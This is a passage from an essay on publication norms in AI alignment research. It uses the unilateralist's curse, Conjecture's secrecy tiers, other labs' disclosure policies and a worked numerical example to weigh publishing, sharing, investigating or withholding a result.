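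Nobody has measured how much alignment research would lose if researchers stopped sharing results, but the loss is probably larger than that. Alignment research has less clear feedback than capability research, so alignment researchers depend more on colleagues to tell them when they have gone wrong. They also depend on each other for ideas to build on. Conjecture reckoned that 99% of ideas aren't solutions and are valuable only because they prompt other people's thinking. Groups that keep secrets from each other may also do the same work twice.

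Secrecy also makes it harder for the field to attract and keep researchers. Researchers who can't show their work struggle to get funding, and newcomers have no way to establish themselves. It is hard to interest academics in research they can't read, and one commenter thought academic support had mattered a good deal for AI policy. Universities are already becoming less central to the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies and well-funded non-profits do an increasing share of safety research.

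Fear of publishing can do damage even when no rule forbids it. Neel Nanda, who objected that newcomers overthink the harm their work could do, often saw them become so anxious that some left the field. Advising them to consult somebody senior first doesn't remove the problem, since many find that frightening too. Nanda said he would write fewer posts if he had to clear each one with a leading researcher. When a newcomer replied that publication is irreversible, Nanda answered that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, and that what matters is how large the consequences are. Another participant agreed with him about newcomers, despite believing that the alignment field had sped up AI considerably. That participant worried about longtime researchers who had made real headway on the central questions of general AI.

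### The unilateralist's curse

If several people hold the same result, the least cautious of them decides whether it becomes public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if everyone wants only the common good. If N people each have an independent chance *p* of misjudging a harmful result as safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

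1 − (1 − p)^N.

If any one of ten people can release a harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe, the chance that it is released is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Requiring more than one person to approve makes this much less likely. The next table also gives the opposite error, assuming that each person has a 10% chance of misjudging a safe result as harmful.

| How many of the ten must approve | A harmful result gets out | A safe result stays secret |
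|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | almost never |
| Two | 26% | almost never |
| Six | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | almost never | 65% |

The last row shows the reverse problem, which Bostrom and colleagues count as part of the curse. A group that gives everybody a veto will block good results as often as a group without rules releases bad ones. A majority vote avoids both errors, but only if people judge independently. If all ten rely on the same mistaken argument, a harmful result gets out 10% of the time under every rule in the table.

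People who can't vote can still correct for the curse by being more cautious individually. In a second model, each person estimates the value of a release with a random error. The true values average zero, and both the values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Somebody who decides alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four, to 1. It rises because a person's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, and in that case the person has probably overestimated the benefit. An author who knows that others hold the same result should therefore want *a* to exceed *Rc* by a clear margin before publishing.

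Everyone who holds the result could discuss it before any of them publishes it, but they may not know who the others are, and telling more people about a dangerous result adds to the danger.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already discourage people from acting alone, and that a further rule against it would mostly hold back progress. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. But the essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where people widely understand the potential harm. Leake and her critics disagree, more or less, about whether capability research is one of these exceptions.

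Wentworth had a different reason for thinking the curse seldom mattered. It applies only to ideas that many people have, and those rarely stay secret for long anyway.

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers not pass on information that others think is unsafe to spread, even if the researchers disagree. The norm exempts anything a researcher already knew or later worked out independently, so nobody can silence a person just by warning them. One critic asked why a researcher should defer to an uninvolved third party, given that almost every idea about AI alarms somebody.

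Secrecy can also backfire, as Bostrom warned. In the late 1970s an American magazine, The Progressive, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and planned to publish the explanation. The government went to court to stop it, which suggested that the article was at least partly right. The case weakened when some of the supposed secrets turned out to be in a students' encyclopedia. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and cited this in a letter urging Stalin to build a bomb. An alignment group known for publishing could send a similar signal if it abruptly fell silent on one subject.

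### The policies of research organisations

Conjecture published the most detailed internal policy in 2022. It covers only information that could speed up progress towards general AI, such as a technique for training networks faster. It also covers the news that the company is using, or is even interested in, a technique that is already in the literature. Every project has one of three levels:

- Secret projects have a written list of the people who may know about them. Members may say outside the list that they work on something secret, but nothing more, unless they have all agreed in writing that a particular fact is safe to share.
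- Private projects are open to named groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation. Members may not post about them publicly. The company wanted to use this level sparingly because its boundaries are vague.
- Public projects are open to everyone, though staff should still use discretion.

Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. A coordinator knows every secret and settles disputes; the chief executive, Connor Leahy, originally held this role. A project can move from secret to private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. It can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. The company was considering Christiano, Wentworth and Yudkowsky, among others, as the trusted outsiders.

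The lists are this short because each added person raises the risk of a leak, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The company fires anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, but generally not staff who report honest mistakes. It also recognised that secrecy is hard on people whose friends are mostly colleagues, and that lonely or stressed employees are more likely to talk, so it considered not assigning anyone to secret projects alone.

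The rules are much better at preventing a harmful release than at preventing needless secrecy. If ten people work on a project and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a safe result, the project stays secret 65% of the time, as in the last row of the table, even before outsiders give their views. Discussion among the members should reduce these errors. The rules also give a lot of power to one person, who decides whether a leak was deliberate and can veto adding someone to a project even when the whole team agrees.

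Other organisations have described their policies in less detail than Conjecture. MIRI, Nate Soares's institute, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, which is close to comparing *a* with *Rc*, and formally reviews difficult cases. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with smaller versions, which let it watch for misuse before releasing the full model.

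These statements show what the organisations intended at the time and are weak evidence of what they do in 2026. Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter and expected that, after some months of experience, it would rewrite the rule on which projects start as secret. MIRI has since moved most of its effort from research to policy and public communication, and Anthropic's weakened promise to pause shows that voluntary commitments can change. A researcher who means to share a result in confidence should ask what the other organisation's rules are now.

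### One result and four options

The researcher with the instruction-following method can compare the main options. The numbers below are invented but are in the same units as the earlier examples. One unit of alignment is a year's work by a field of 500 people, one unit of capability is about five weeks of progress, R is 0.1, and AI is ten years away.

Suppose first that the researcher publishes everything now. Other alignment researchers will use the method in work worth 25 person-years, so *a* is 0.05. The spillover, *c*, depends on whether the large companies already have something just as good. The researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that they do, in which case publication mainly helps smaller companies and *c* is 0.1. If they don't, *c* is 1.1, or 40 days. The average of *c* is therefore 0.3, and publishing adds 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.02 units of alignment work, or 10 person-years.

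If the researcher withholds the method, nobody else can use it. The researcher can still apply it privately, which is worth perhaps 0.005.

Sharing the result with ten colleagues might be worth 0.03. If each has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 40%, and a leak has the same effect as publication. On average, *a* is then 0.038 and *c* is 0.12.

Finally, the researcher can wait six months to find out whether the large companies already have an equivalent, for instance by testing the method on bigger models or asking in confidence. The researcher then publishes if the companies have one and keeps the method secret if they don't. The delay reduces the alignment value by 5%, because it takes up half a year out of ten.

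| Option | a | c | a − Rc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Share with ten colleagues | 0.038 | 0.12 | +0.026 |
| Investigate for six months, then decide | 0.039 | 0.08 | +0.031 |
| Publish in full now | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.020 |

Every option does more good than harm, so a researcher who asked only whether publishing passes that test would miss two better options. Withholding ranks last because it gives up nearly all the alignment value to avoid a spillover that is probably small.

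Waiting helps here only because the researcher learns something. If the six months brought no new information and the researcher published anyway, the value would be 0.0175, worse than publishing at once. Waiting just for rivals to catch up gains very little, because a method they are about to find is replaceable. The investigation doesn't have to be perfect. If it missed half of the cases with a large spillover, the value would still be about 0.024.

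If a leak would reach everyone, the comparison between private sharing and publication doesn't depend on how likely a leak is. At worst, a leak turns private sharing into publication, so sharing is better as long as the colleagues' work is worth more than the 0.02 that publication would add. If a leak reached only one large company, much of the spillover would occur without the alignment benefit, and the chance of a leak would matter a great deal.

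The researcher could also publish quietly, leaving out the test scores and not promoting the paper. Suppose this lost half of the alignment readers and three quarters of the capability readers. The value would be 0.025 − 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0175, slightly less than for full publication, even though the paper's ratio of alignment to capability would double. Kosoy's objection applies here because quiet publication loses too many useful readers along with the harmful ones.

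The ranking of the options depends on how much open discussion adds. If criticism and follow-up work by strangers doubled the alignment value of publication to 0.1, publishing immediately would be worth 0.070, slightly more than the 0.069 from investigating first. If the alignment value stayed at its original level but R were 0.2, publishing immediately would do harm (−0.01), while investigating first would still be worth 0.023.
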